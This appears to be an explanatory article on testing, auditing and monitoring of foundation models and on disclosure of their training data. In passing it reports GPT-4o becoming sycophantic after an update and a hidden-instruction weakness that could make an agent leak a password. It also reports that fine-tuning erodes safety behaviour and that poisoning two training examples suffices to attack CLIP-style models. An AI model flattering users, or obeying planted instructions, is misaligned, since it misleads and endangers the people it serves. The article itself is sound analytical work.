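# Testing, training data governance and auditing of foundation models, and monitoring after release

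## What a foundation model is and what assessing one involves

A foundation model is a large artificial-intelligence model trained on a broad range of data and then adapted, or just instructed, to do many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models, and others produce images or predict the structure of proteins. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. One model can be used in thousands of products, many of which did not exist when its developer tested it.

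Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), a group of more than 100 people convened at Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose "foundation" because the model is incomplete in itself but serves as the common basis for many others. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it doesn't convey that the model is unfinished. They also warned that every product built on a flawed model can inherit the flaw. That is a good reason for people outside the developer to want these models checked, but checking them is hard because they are unfinished.

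### From training data to product

Developers start by collecting text, images and other material from across the internet. They and the data workers they employ remove duplicates and some harmful content, and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from.

In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and a learning procedure adjusts its weights (the numerical strengths of the connections inside it) to reduce its errors. Many language models learn by predicting the next word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model" with a wide range of abilities that nobody wrote in by hand, some of them unexpected. For example, GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, could take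 on a new task from a plain description in its instructions. Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody had trained it specifically for this or anticipated it. A test plan written beforehand would not have covered that ability.

Developers then use post-training to steer the base model towards the behaviour they want. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. They typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Post-training has grown a great deal, and *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that it now uses about as much data as the entire pretraining of GPT-3. The same paper describes developers tailoring post-training to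 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks used to compare models. Findings about a base model may therefore reveal little about the model people use, and a good benchmark score may partly reflect preparation for that benchmark.

People use a model as part of a system, which also includes instructions, tools, filters, an interface and the people who work with it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Developers also add "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan, use tools and act over many steps.

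Developers release foundation models in two main ways. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let others send requests through an interface, which lets it observe those requests and change or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Outsiders can then study the model directly, but the developer cannot recall it, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and much of its use goes unmonitored.

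On either route, the model then passes to downstream developers, the companies or individuals who build products on a model made by someone else. One might write instructions for a customer-service chatbot, and another might retrain the model on X-ray images. Meanwhile, the original developer keeps collecting feedback and issuing updates, so development continues after release.

### Why one specification is not enough

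Most product safety work starts from the product's purpose. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes how United States law requires medical device manufacturers to document at each stage of development that the product matches its "intended use". The intended use also determines how strict the controls are, so a tongue depressor is regulated more lightly than a deep brain implant. The paper points out that the same algorithm could be used to identify cats or tumours, with very different risks.

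A single-purpose classifier, such as a program that decides whether two photographs show the same face, fits this scheme well. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a study of policing, explains why such a tool is practical to assess. The builders fix the task in advance, and labelled examples define a correct answer. Testers can then calculate an error rate, break it down by age or ethnicity, and expect the findings from one deployment to be informative about the next. Such tools can still be unsafe, and criminal justice has seen plenty of bad ones, but people can establish what is wrong with them.

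If a police officer has a foundation model summarise a witness statement, many different summaries would be acceptable. A poor one could mislead by leaving out the fact that mattered, even if every sentence in it were true. There is no settled definition of a good summary on which to base a test, which makes it hard to achieve construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Tests can fall short even for code, which should be easier to assess because software can check it. Relins and Birks cite 2025 work by Rein which found that code from these models often passed its automatic tests but was still unfit for use.

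Relins and Birks conclude that accuracy "cannot be quantified over unbounded outputs", and they want police forces to pause operational use. The conclusion seems too sweeping for some products. If a downstream developer uses a model only to sort incoming reports into ten categories, there are correct answers, and an error rate can be measured. They would reply that a model keeps its dispositions when it is built into a tool that only looks narrow. That is a fair caution about whatever else the tool might do, but the error rate on sorting is still meaningful.

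The surroundings of the model matter as well. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed product as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M stands for the model's weights, S for the scaffolding (instructions, memory, tools, interface) and C for the context, including who the users are and who supervises them. Someone who tests M alone cannot work out B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference. Their illustration is a pair of imagined clinical products with identical weights. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first response. The other makes the model obtain the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. No test of the weights could tell these products apart.

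They also ran an experiment with 180 transcripts from three leading models under four kinds of scaffolding. Scaffolding that instructed the model to help users verify its answers raised one model to the top of the scale for that quality but had no measurable effect on another. So a developer who has tested a safeguard on one model cannot assume it will work on a different one.

### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

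An evaluation is a test, run under set conditions, that measures a model's capability (what it can do) or its propensity (what it tends to do in ordinary use). Evaluators need different tests for the two, because a model might be able to write malicious software if someone presses it hard, yet almost never produce any for ordinary users.

An evaluation can show what results a model produced with particular instructions and tools. A success is good evidence that the model has a capability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, since other instructions might have drawn it out. Conclusions about how the model behaves in the world require further inference, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests before release and usefulness or risk in practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its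 own model, says that control of a deployed model depends on whether results from before deployment still hold afterwards. Some of the gap comes from what test designers leave out. Vishwarupe and colleagues had independent coders review 16 benchmarks and found none that scored whether an answer helps the user check it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, adds that no test of outputs can measure factors such as the oversight a product gets and the population exposed to it.

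An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, models and practices against a stated standard. Auditors may run evaluations, but they can also read internal documents, interview staff and find out whether a company followed the procedures it advertised. They cannot settle a dispute about the standard itself. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts how the news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer answered that the tool was fair by another definition, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Both sides had evidence for their claims, but they were using different definitions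 of fairness.

An audit's findings also depend on how much the auditors saw and for how long. Auditors can reflect this in an assurance level, a graded statement of how much confidence their conclusions deserve.

Monitoring is measurement after a model or system has gone into use. It can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, because real users supply the inputs. But correct answers are seldom available during real use and may arrive late or never, so whoever is monitoring may see that behaviour has changed without knowing whether it has become worse. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software use the same model in very different ways, and an overall average, such as one for toxic language, could hide a problem confined to one of those groups. Monitoring may also detect a harm only after somebody has suffered it.

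A model is assessable when people can state claims about it, someone other than its developer can check those claims, and the claims can be withdrawn once they stop being true. The first two conditions are close to what *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) calls auditability, the capacity of a system and the processes behind it to undergo systematic and independent evaluation. The paper distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information, and from explainability, which is whether people can follow how a system reaches its decisions. For example, a company can publish a great deal about a model and still keep no logs that would let an outsider check a specific claim. The third condition is more demanding because someone has to notice that a claim is no longer true.

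### How an assessment goes out of date

An auditor's finding can become outdated, most obviously because the model or the system changes. For example, an auditor might approve a clinical product that collects a patient's allergies before giving advice, and the developer might later drop this step to save doctors time. The weights are the same, but the finding no longer describes the product. An update to the weights, the filters or the tools could have the same effect, perhaps less visibly.

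People can put a foundation model to new uses without changing the model. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, and the model also learned detailed features of human faces. OpenAI's documentation put facial recognition out of scope, but Bommasani and colleagues observed that people could repurpose CLIP for it. An assessment of how well CLIP labels images would not measure how often it confuses two people.

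Finally, a test may stop distinguishing between models as they improve. GLUE is a benchmark that combines performance on several language tasks into one score for comparing models. Models soon reached the level of non-expert humans on it, so a high score, though still accurate, became much less useful for choosing between them. Researchers then built a harder successor, SuperGLUE.

### The three-layered audit

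Methods for auditing AI are older than the term "foundation model". The 2020 framework of Raji and colleagues, written largely by Google staff, covers audits that a company carries out on itself before launching a product. In its five stages, auditors define the intended use and possible harms, map the people and components involved, collect the documents, test the system, and then weigh the results against the company's declared principles and decide what to fix. They may recommend that the company abandon the product. Internal auditors can see training data and intermediate models that outsiders usually cannot, but, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge, they share interests with the company they are auditing. The paper's two worked examples, a smile detector for photo booths and a tool for screening reports of child abuse, are imaginary systems that each have one purpose, known from the start.

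*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes outside audits at three layers for models whose purpose is not known. The auditors work with the developer and pass their findings from one layer to another.

| Layer | What auditors examine | When | What they need to see | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, incentives, risk management and division of responsibility | Before release | Staff, internal documents, training data | Intended and disallowed uses; a record of how the developer built the model |
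| Model | Capabilities and limits of the model itself | After initial training, before release | The model's parameters, training objectives and data | Known limits, for those who build or audit products |
| Application | A product's legality, its fit with the model's intended uses, its effects on people | Before launch and continuously afterwards | Often only inputs, outputs and public documentation | Logs of real effects, for redesign of the model |

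Mökander and colleagues argue for auditing both foundation models and the products built on them, because although harm happens in products, some risks are easier to manage upstream. Training data is the clearest example. Bommasani and colleagues report an attack on CLIP-style models that required tampering with as few as two of three million training examples. An auditor who saw only the inputs and outputs of one finished product would be unlikely to trace a fault to the tampered data.

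The middle layer is the hardest to carry out because auditors must judge a model apart from any particular use. The paper suggests assessing qualities that carry over into products, and proposes four: performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, resistance to the extraction of training data, and truthfulness. For truthfulness, it mentions TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but notes that a strong score would not show that a model is truthful in a specialised field. It leaves unjust discrimination mostly to the application layer, because what counts as unjust varies with the setting and the jurisdiction.

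Addressing change over time is also mainly a task for application-layer audits. Most existing AI audits were done once or at intervals, and the paper argues that such snapshots cannot give meaningful assurance about models of this kind.

This procedure is a blueprint based on a review of 126 documents and more than 20 interviews, and the paper does not report a trial of all of it. The paper leaves open who should do the auditing, and it exempts downstream developers from governance audits because there are too many of them to audit in practice. The procedure works best while only a few organisations can train and distribute such models. When many people retrain a downloadable model and upload their own versions, it is unclear which version an auditor should examine, or when.

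## Choosing what to assess when one model has many uses

Nobody can test a foundation model in every product that people might build on it, so an assessor has to choose what to assess. Suppose a bank uses a model to answer customers, a software company uses it in an agent that edits code, and a clinic uses it to summarise doctors' notes. Whether the model is safe and reliable is too vague a question for any test to settle, because a reliable answer about overdraft fees, a reliable code change and a reliable summary share almost nothing that an assessor could measure.

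### From a question to a claim

An assessor can break the question into claims, each of which names a behaviour, a population of uses, a threshold and the conditions under which it holds. For the clinic, one claim might be:

> When the summariser processes English-language outpatient notes from this clinic, at least 99% of its summaries include every allergy in the note, as long as the vendor doesn't change the model version or instructions.

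The behaviour is narrow enough that two people marking the same summary would nearly always agree, which they might not if the claim were that summaries are "accurate". The population leaves out hospital discharge letters, so nobody should cite the result for those. The threshold means that a test can show the claim to be false, as long as the assessor tests enough notes to keep sampling error small. The threshold should depend on how often doctors make the same mistake now. If the clinic's doctors currently overlook an allergy in one note in 200, a tool that misses one in 100 would make things worse. The clinic can use the conditions to decide when to stop relying on the finding.

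Claims about safety can take the same form. The software company might claim that its agent deletes files outside the project folder in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. No amount of testing would support the claim that it never does so.

Vendors have a reason to leave a product's intended uses vague, since a product for every purpose is easier to sell. But this could bring the product under the European Union's rules for high-risk uses. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, describes draft guidance from the European Commission under which a product counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. The high-risk rules, which cover areas such as employment and law enforcement, apply from 2 December 2027.

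### Model, system and organisation

A claim about a model covers its weights under set instructions. A claim about a system also covers the filters, tools and users. A claim about an organisation covers what its people do, such as whether anyone tests new versions or can stop a release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one set of claims about organisations. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. An auditor can check whether someone holds each responsibility and has the staff, money, information and computing power to carry it out.

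Evidence about a model supports some conclusions about the systems built on it better than others. If testers get the model to write working malicious software, any product that contains it might do the same unless the builders prevent it. A clinic learns much less from the model's high score on medical questions, because the clinic's notes and instructions differ from the testers'. Evidence about a system is also a limited guide to the model. A bank's chat service might go a year without giving an offensive answer because a filter caught them all, and another company using the same model without that filter would not have that protection.

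Evidence about an organisation mainly helps outsiders decide how far to trust its reported results. An organisation with good procedures can still produce a bad model, but a model's faults can reveal weaknesses in the procedures behind it. For example, *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the company's published rules for its models. OpenAI attributed the fault to how it had weighted feedback signals.

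### Testing models against their developers' own rules

Assessors can use published rules as a list of behaviours to test. Ahmed and colleagues took 46 statements from OpenAI's rules, 49 from Anthropic's and 23 from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, a research chatbot from Google's DeepMind laboratory. They had GPT-4.1 devise situations to test each statement. For a rule about being "rationally optimistic", one situation involved a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. GPT-4.1 turned the situations into prompts, answered them and rated its own answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the ratings to guide the search for further prompts. They kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all, and checked a small sample by hand.

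Sixteen models from six developers answered the prompts. Three of them, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also judged whether each answer followed the rule. The main measure, "three-way consistency", checks whether a developer's model follows that developer's own rules, as judged by the developer's own model. Ahmed and colleagues regard this as a minimum standard, since a developer can hardly object to its own rules and its own judge. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%.

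The researchers chose prompts that drew out violations as well as compliance, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models follow their rules in ordinary use. They tested the models in single text exchanges, outside any product, and developers have since replaced those models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

The ranking is also unreliable because each developer's models were tested against different rules and scored by a different judge. Judges could differ by more than nine percentage points on the same model and rules, which exceeds the gap of under six points between Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's score depends on rules that predate its Gemini models, and the researchers expanded the wording of the Anthropic and Google rules and added examples.

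Some apparent violations were good answers. When a user asked how to resuscitate a friend lying unconscious beside a pool, three models gave instructions for CPR. Every judge marked these answers as breaking OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm, which called for a disclaimer and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording and the judges' overly literal application of it.

They also asked three people to label 60 answers. Pairs of raters scored between −0.02 and 0.23 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers note that most answers complied with the rules, which lowers this statistic. Even so, they had no firm human standard for checking the judges.

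SpecEval is more useful for finding rules and answers that deserve a closer look than for ranking developers. Generating the material cost about $60 and judging it about $25, and the researchers needed no special access to the models.

### How failures pass into products

Testers can miss problems in a product if they examine its components one at a time. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call it a "cascade" when components affect one another and the effects accumulate. They imagine an employer's mental-health chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database supplies recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A third-party AI service classifies the situation as a crisis, and the company's server passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply. As a result, a passing moment of stress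 is treated as a high-priority case with a formal report.

An auditor who tested only the language model might find that it responds well to a crisis, while one who tested the whole chatbot might notice the overreaction but be unable to tell which component caused it. The clinic could have a similar problem if its software shortens long notes before the model receives them. The summary could be faithful to the shortened note but omit an allergy listed in the full one.

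The components around a model can add information, alter how the model behaves, bring in a user's history, remove content or change how it is presented. Different companies often control these components, and each typically sees only its own part. Published weights help an auditor inspect the model, but the software around it may remain closed. Agents are harder still to trace, because they can choose tools as they work and so use a different combination for each task.

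Neumann and Singh offer a conceptual argument with no experiments, so they show how such failures could arise but not how common they are. The research directions they propose include tracing data through the points where components meet and testing different configurations. The clinic's vendor could start by saving the text that enters and leaves each component, then rerunning the same notes without the shortening step.

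### What fine-tuning does to safety behaviour

A downstream developer who fine-tunes a model changes its weights, which can have unintended effects. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, which are harmless collections of general instructions. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts that both models then gave more harmful responses on average. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites this and later work as showing that 100 harmless examples can severely weaken safety. Screening for toxic content doesn't prevent this, because the data contains none. One explanation, summarised in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response, which leaves it vulnerable to further training.

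The damage can vary widely between medical versions of the same model. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) measured how often models gave unsafe responses to high-risk medical questions. The rate was 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, 4.8% for one medical version of it, and 61.2% for another, called UltraMedical. Medical training data alone therefore can't explain UltraMedical's larger increase, and the paper points to the training objective as another factor.

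Most other comparisons show some deterioration. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model with their medical versions. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger, so greater size did not prevent the decline in this test. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medically fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than its base model on every safety measure in the study.

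*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a more mixed pattern. Three families of medical models became less safe, while UltraMedical consistently improved, although a model of that name had the worst result above. Different model versions or test questions could explain the contrast. Either way, a developer who ran only one of these tests would have formed the wrong general impression.

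Scoring can also mislead. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts incoherently and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers. The apparent effect of fine-tuning could change with the benchmark or judge. They recommend fine-tuning towards a specific capability goal and measuring that capability alongside safety.

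Most of this evidence comes from small open models, and the size of the effect in the largest current ones is less clear. It still shows that a safety result for the original model should not be assumed to hold for a fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning can also weaken ordinary abilities. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that light fine-tuning at the information company Thomson Reuters improved the targeted tasks while other capabilities deteriorated. An organisation may inherit such changes without training a model itself, because, as *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) notes, it can download a model that others have fine-tuned and use it without repeating the original safety training.

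### When a modifier becomes the provider

If fine-tuning can invalidate a safety result, someone has to be responsible for checking the model again. EU law places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address whether someone who modifies a model becomes a provider.

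The European Commission (2025) considers a downstream modifier to be the new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same threshold and adds that most fine-tuning will fall below it.

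A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original figure uses a fixed substitute. This is one-third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations are presumed to have systemic risk.

This threshold is far above the amount of training that can alter a model's safety behaviour. The Commission reasons that computing power is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Someone who retrains all of a model's weights would therefore need about a third as much data as the original developer to reach the threshold. If the developer used 15 trillion words, the modifier would reach it at about 5 trillion. Five passes over 100 examples of 500 words each would amount to 250,000 words, or one sixty-millionth of the original training.

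A company whose modification exceeds the threshold becomes a new provider, but it only has to document the modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the full duties for such models, including evaluation. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and describes the test as forward-looking. More could meet it as companies move beyond light fine-tuning. Lorica describes Thomson Reuters continuing the pretraining of an open-weight model on its own data, and names Cursor, Cisco and Reddit among the companies exploring similar approaches.

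The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Anyone who modifies a model but stays below the compute threshold may still have duties as the provider of a finished product. The compute test is a poor guide to when a model needs retesting, so the clinic's vendor should not use it to decide that.

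### Products that fail together

An assessor who examines products one at a time can also miss the harm they do together. Suppose two employers use screening tools that each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, 1% of qualified applicants are rejected by both. If both tools depend on the same model and make the same mistakes, the figure is 10%, and an applicant wrongly rejected by the first employer gains nothing by applying to the second. Neither employer could detect this from its own error rate, which is 10% in either case.

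*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still reduce overall welfare. In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of how far separate systems exclude the same people, and found support for the idea that shared components make this worse. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that models trained to imitate a larger one could inherit its exploitable weaknesses.

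Buying models from different developers may reduce shared errors less than one would expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some correlation would arise even among sensible forecasters who had never shared a model or a source, because the paper measures error as the gap between the forecast probability and what happened. When something unlikely happens, they all err in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measurement of excess agreement depends on the baseline for independence and the choice of models and questions. Some estimates almost disappear when the analyst changes these choices.

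An assessor can run the same cases through several products built on one model and count how often they all fail on the same case. That count matters to a rejected applicant whatever the cause of the failures. To attribute the failures to the shared model, the assessor would also need to test comparable products that use other models.

### One model in a bank, a coding tool and a clinic

Suppose the three products from the start of this section use the same model version. The bank adds its own policy documents and a filter, the software company lets its agent run commands, and the clinic's vendor fine-tunes the model on 5,000 old notes and summaries.

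| Evidence | Bank's chat service | Coding agent | Clinic's summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of the original training data and the developer's procedures | Carry over | Carry over | Carry over, but the vendor must add records of its 5,000 notes |
| A finding that hidden instructions in a document can mislead the model | Carries over as a warning | Carries over as a warning | Carries over as a warning |
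| Refusal of harmful requests | Test again with the bank's instructions and filter | Test again, looking at the agent's actions as well as its words | Test again on the fine-tuned weights |
| Accuracy | Compare answers with the bank's current terms | Check that changes work and that maintainers would accept them | Have clinicians look for omissions and inventions |
| Human oversight | Find out whether customers can reach staff | Find out who approves risky commands | Find out whether doctors still read the full note |

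Evidence about how the developer made the model and what weaknesses testers have found in it applies to all three products. Each product also needs new evidence on how well it performs its task and whether people catch its mistakes.

The same weakness can have different consequences in different uses. A hidden instruction might make the bank's service misstate a fee or make the coding agent send out a password. If the developer fixes the weakness, the bank and the software company can switch to the new version, but the clinic's vendor would have to fine-tune that version and test it again.

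### Testing the model or testing each use

Testing the general model makes economic sense because one good investigation by the developer or an outside auditor can inform thousands of products. Few clinics, for example, could afford to repeat it. Testing the model can also uncover dangerous capabilities before anyone builds them into a product. Only the developer can repair faults in the original weights, and if assessors looked only at individual products, each might treat a shared fault as specific to one product.

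The argument for testing each use is that many of the claims people care about can only be made once someone has chosen a use. No general test can establish how often a clinic's patient summaries omit an allergy, and passing one could do harm if the clinic took the result as a reason not to check.

A bad test result on the general model can be enough to reject it for a use, but a good result is rarely enough to approve it. It makes sense to test the model first, mainly for hazards that many products would share, and then test each product on the few claims its users depend on most. A tool that suggests recipes needs much less testing than a summariser used in a clinic.

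That division of labour works only if model developers pass on what they learn. The AI Act requires them to give downstream developers documentation on a model's capabilities and limitations, with exemptions for some open-source models. The European Commission's list of what this documentation covers includes intended tasks, technical specifications, integration requirements and information about data, but not evaluation results. Model developers must record those results for the authorities, who can request them. The clinic's vendor may therefore have to pay for tests that the model's developer has already run.

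## Recording training data and checking its effects

Much of the evidence that carries over from one product to another concerns the training data. An assessor may want to know whether a model learned from pirated books or whether the developer removed instructions for making weapons. Developers have to keep records as they go, because they filter, mix and replace trillions of words before training ends, and nobody can easily reconstruct the data afterwards.

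### What a developer should record

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a time-ordered log of technical events and of the decisions people make about them. For training data, the log would hold:

- the source of each part of the data and how the developer collected it
- the licence and any restrictions on use
- the rules for filtering out unwanted material and for deduplication, which means removing repeated text
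- the version of the dataset that went into each training run
- approvals, with the name of whoever gave them, their reasons and any conditions
- waivers, which are exceptions to the usual rules, such as permission to use a source that would normally be off limits

Experiment-tracking software already records much of the technical information, but the decisions tend to be scattered across emails and tickets. Waivers could be especially useful to an auditor because each one documents a decision to go ahead despite a known problem.

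Records of routine data cleaning can matter too. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in a widely used web dataset. Models trained on deduplicated data reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often. An assessor worried about leaks of personal data would therefore want to know how thoroughly the developer removed duplicates.

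To expose tampering, Ojewale and colleagues link the entries with hashes. A hash is a short string that software calculates from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data changes the string. The hash of each entry covers its own contents and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the entry and H is the hash function. Anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the paper suggests adding digital signatures or registering hashes with an outside timestamping service. Even then, an auditor can't detect an event that nobody logged or a statement that was false when entered.

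The paper comes with a small open-source library that works with common fine-tuning software. The library shows that the idea is practical for downstream developers, but the paper does not test it on the pretraining of a large model. The clinic's vendor from the previous section could use something like it to log the 5,000 notes and link them to each version of the summariser. If the clinic later found that it had no right to share 300 of the notes, the vendor could identify the versions trained on them.

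### What outsiders get to see

Outsiders usually get a much shorter account of the training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out its form. The summary must cover every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, but the detail required depends on the type of data.

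| Type of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Material scraped from websites | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
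| User data | Whether the developer used any, and which of its services supplied it |
| AI-generated data | Names of any models on the market that produced it, and information about other models used |
| Anything else, including data labelled by people | A description in words |

Small companies may list fewer domains. All developers give the total amount of data only in broad bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), so one model in this band could have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another. Developers don't have to give the share of data that came from each source. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for choosing broad bands over the precise figures that Open Future had proposed.

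Developers must also describe how they respect website owners' opt-outs and how they remove illegal content. They don't have to describe data selection for other purposes, so a developer that filtered out legal but dangerous biology papers could omit that from its description, although it would be important to a safety assessor.

The EU's AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the data. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish the completed form.

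California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data that includes the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. They must also explain how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose and disclose whether they used synthetic data (data generated by AI). The law sets no penalty of its own and doesn't specifically assign any agency to check the summaries. The AI company xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

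Developers were slow to publish the EU summaries. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They used 242 criteria to grade five documents from other providers on transparency and on usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. Apertus, a Swiss model family, got an A and an A+. Microsoft's document for Phi-4, which was not labelled as an EU summary, got a D and an F. In response to the template's question about data collection, Microsoft had written that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

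More summaries have appeared since. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running survey by the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group behind that paper, lists 80 summaries. It also lists 46 other models that seem to need a summary but for which the group could find none. It grades OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 C and D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro C+ and C.

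AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes concrete causes for the low grades. Most developers say they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which dated version, so nobody can look up which pages it contained. The group found no developer that listed the domains it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Some wording is too vague to tell whether the developer did anything. For example, Microsoft writes that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

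These grades depend on how well a developer has filled in a form. Bria, an image model trained only on licensed material, scored 95% for usefulness in the January study partly because licensed data needs little disclosure. One person did the scoring and a second verified it, so small differences between grades shouldn't count for much.

In August 2026, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that had not published the summary, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has also opened channels for complainants, whistleblowers and downstream developers. The clinic's vendor could use the channel for downstream developers if its supplier's documentation was inadequate.

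*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a Stanford-based index, is the broadest comparison of what companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. On average, companies satisfied 31% of the 12 indicators about how they acquire data and 15% of the five about the data itself, such as its size and languages.

A few high scorers raised those averages well above the medians, which were 17% for acquisition and 0% for the data itself. IBM scored 100% on both, while OpenAI scored 8% and 0%, Anthropic 25% and 0%, and Google 33% and 0%. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model.

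The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this overstates any decline in openness because 55 of the indicators were new, the researchers made others stricter, and the set of companies changed. The scores apply to each company's flagship model as of May 2025, before the EU summaries were due.

### Was a given text in the training data?

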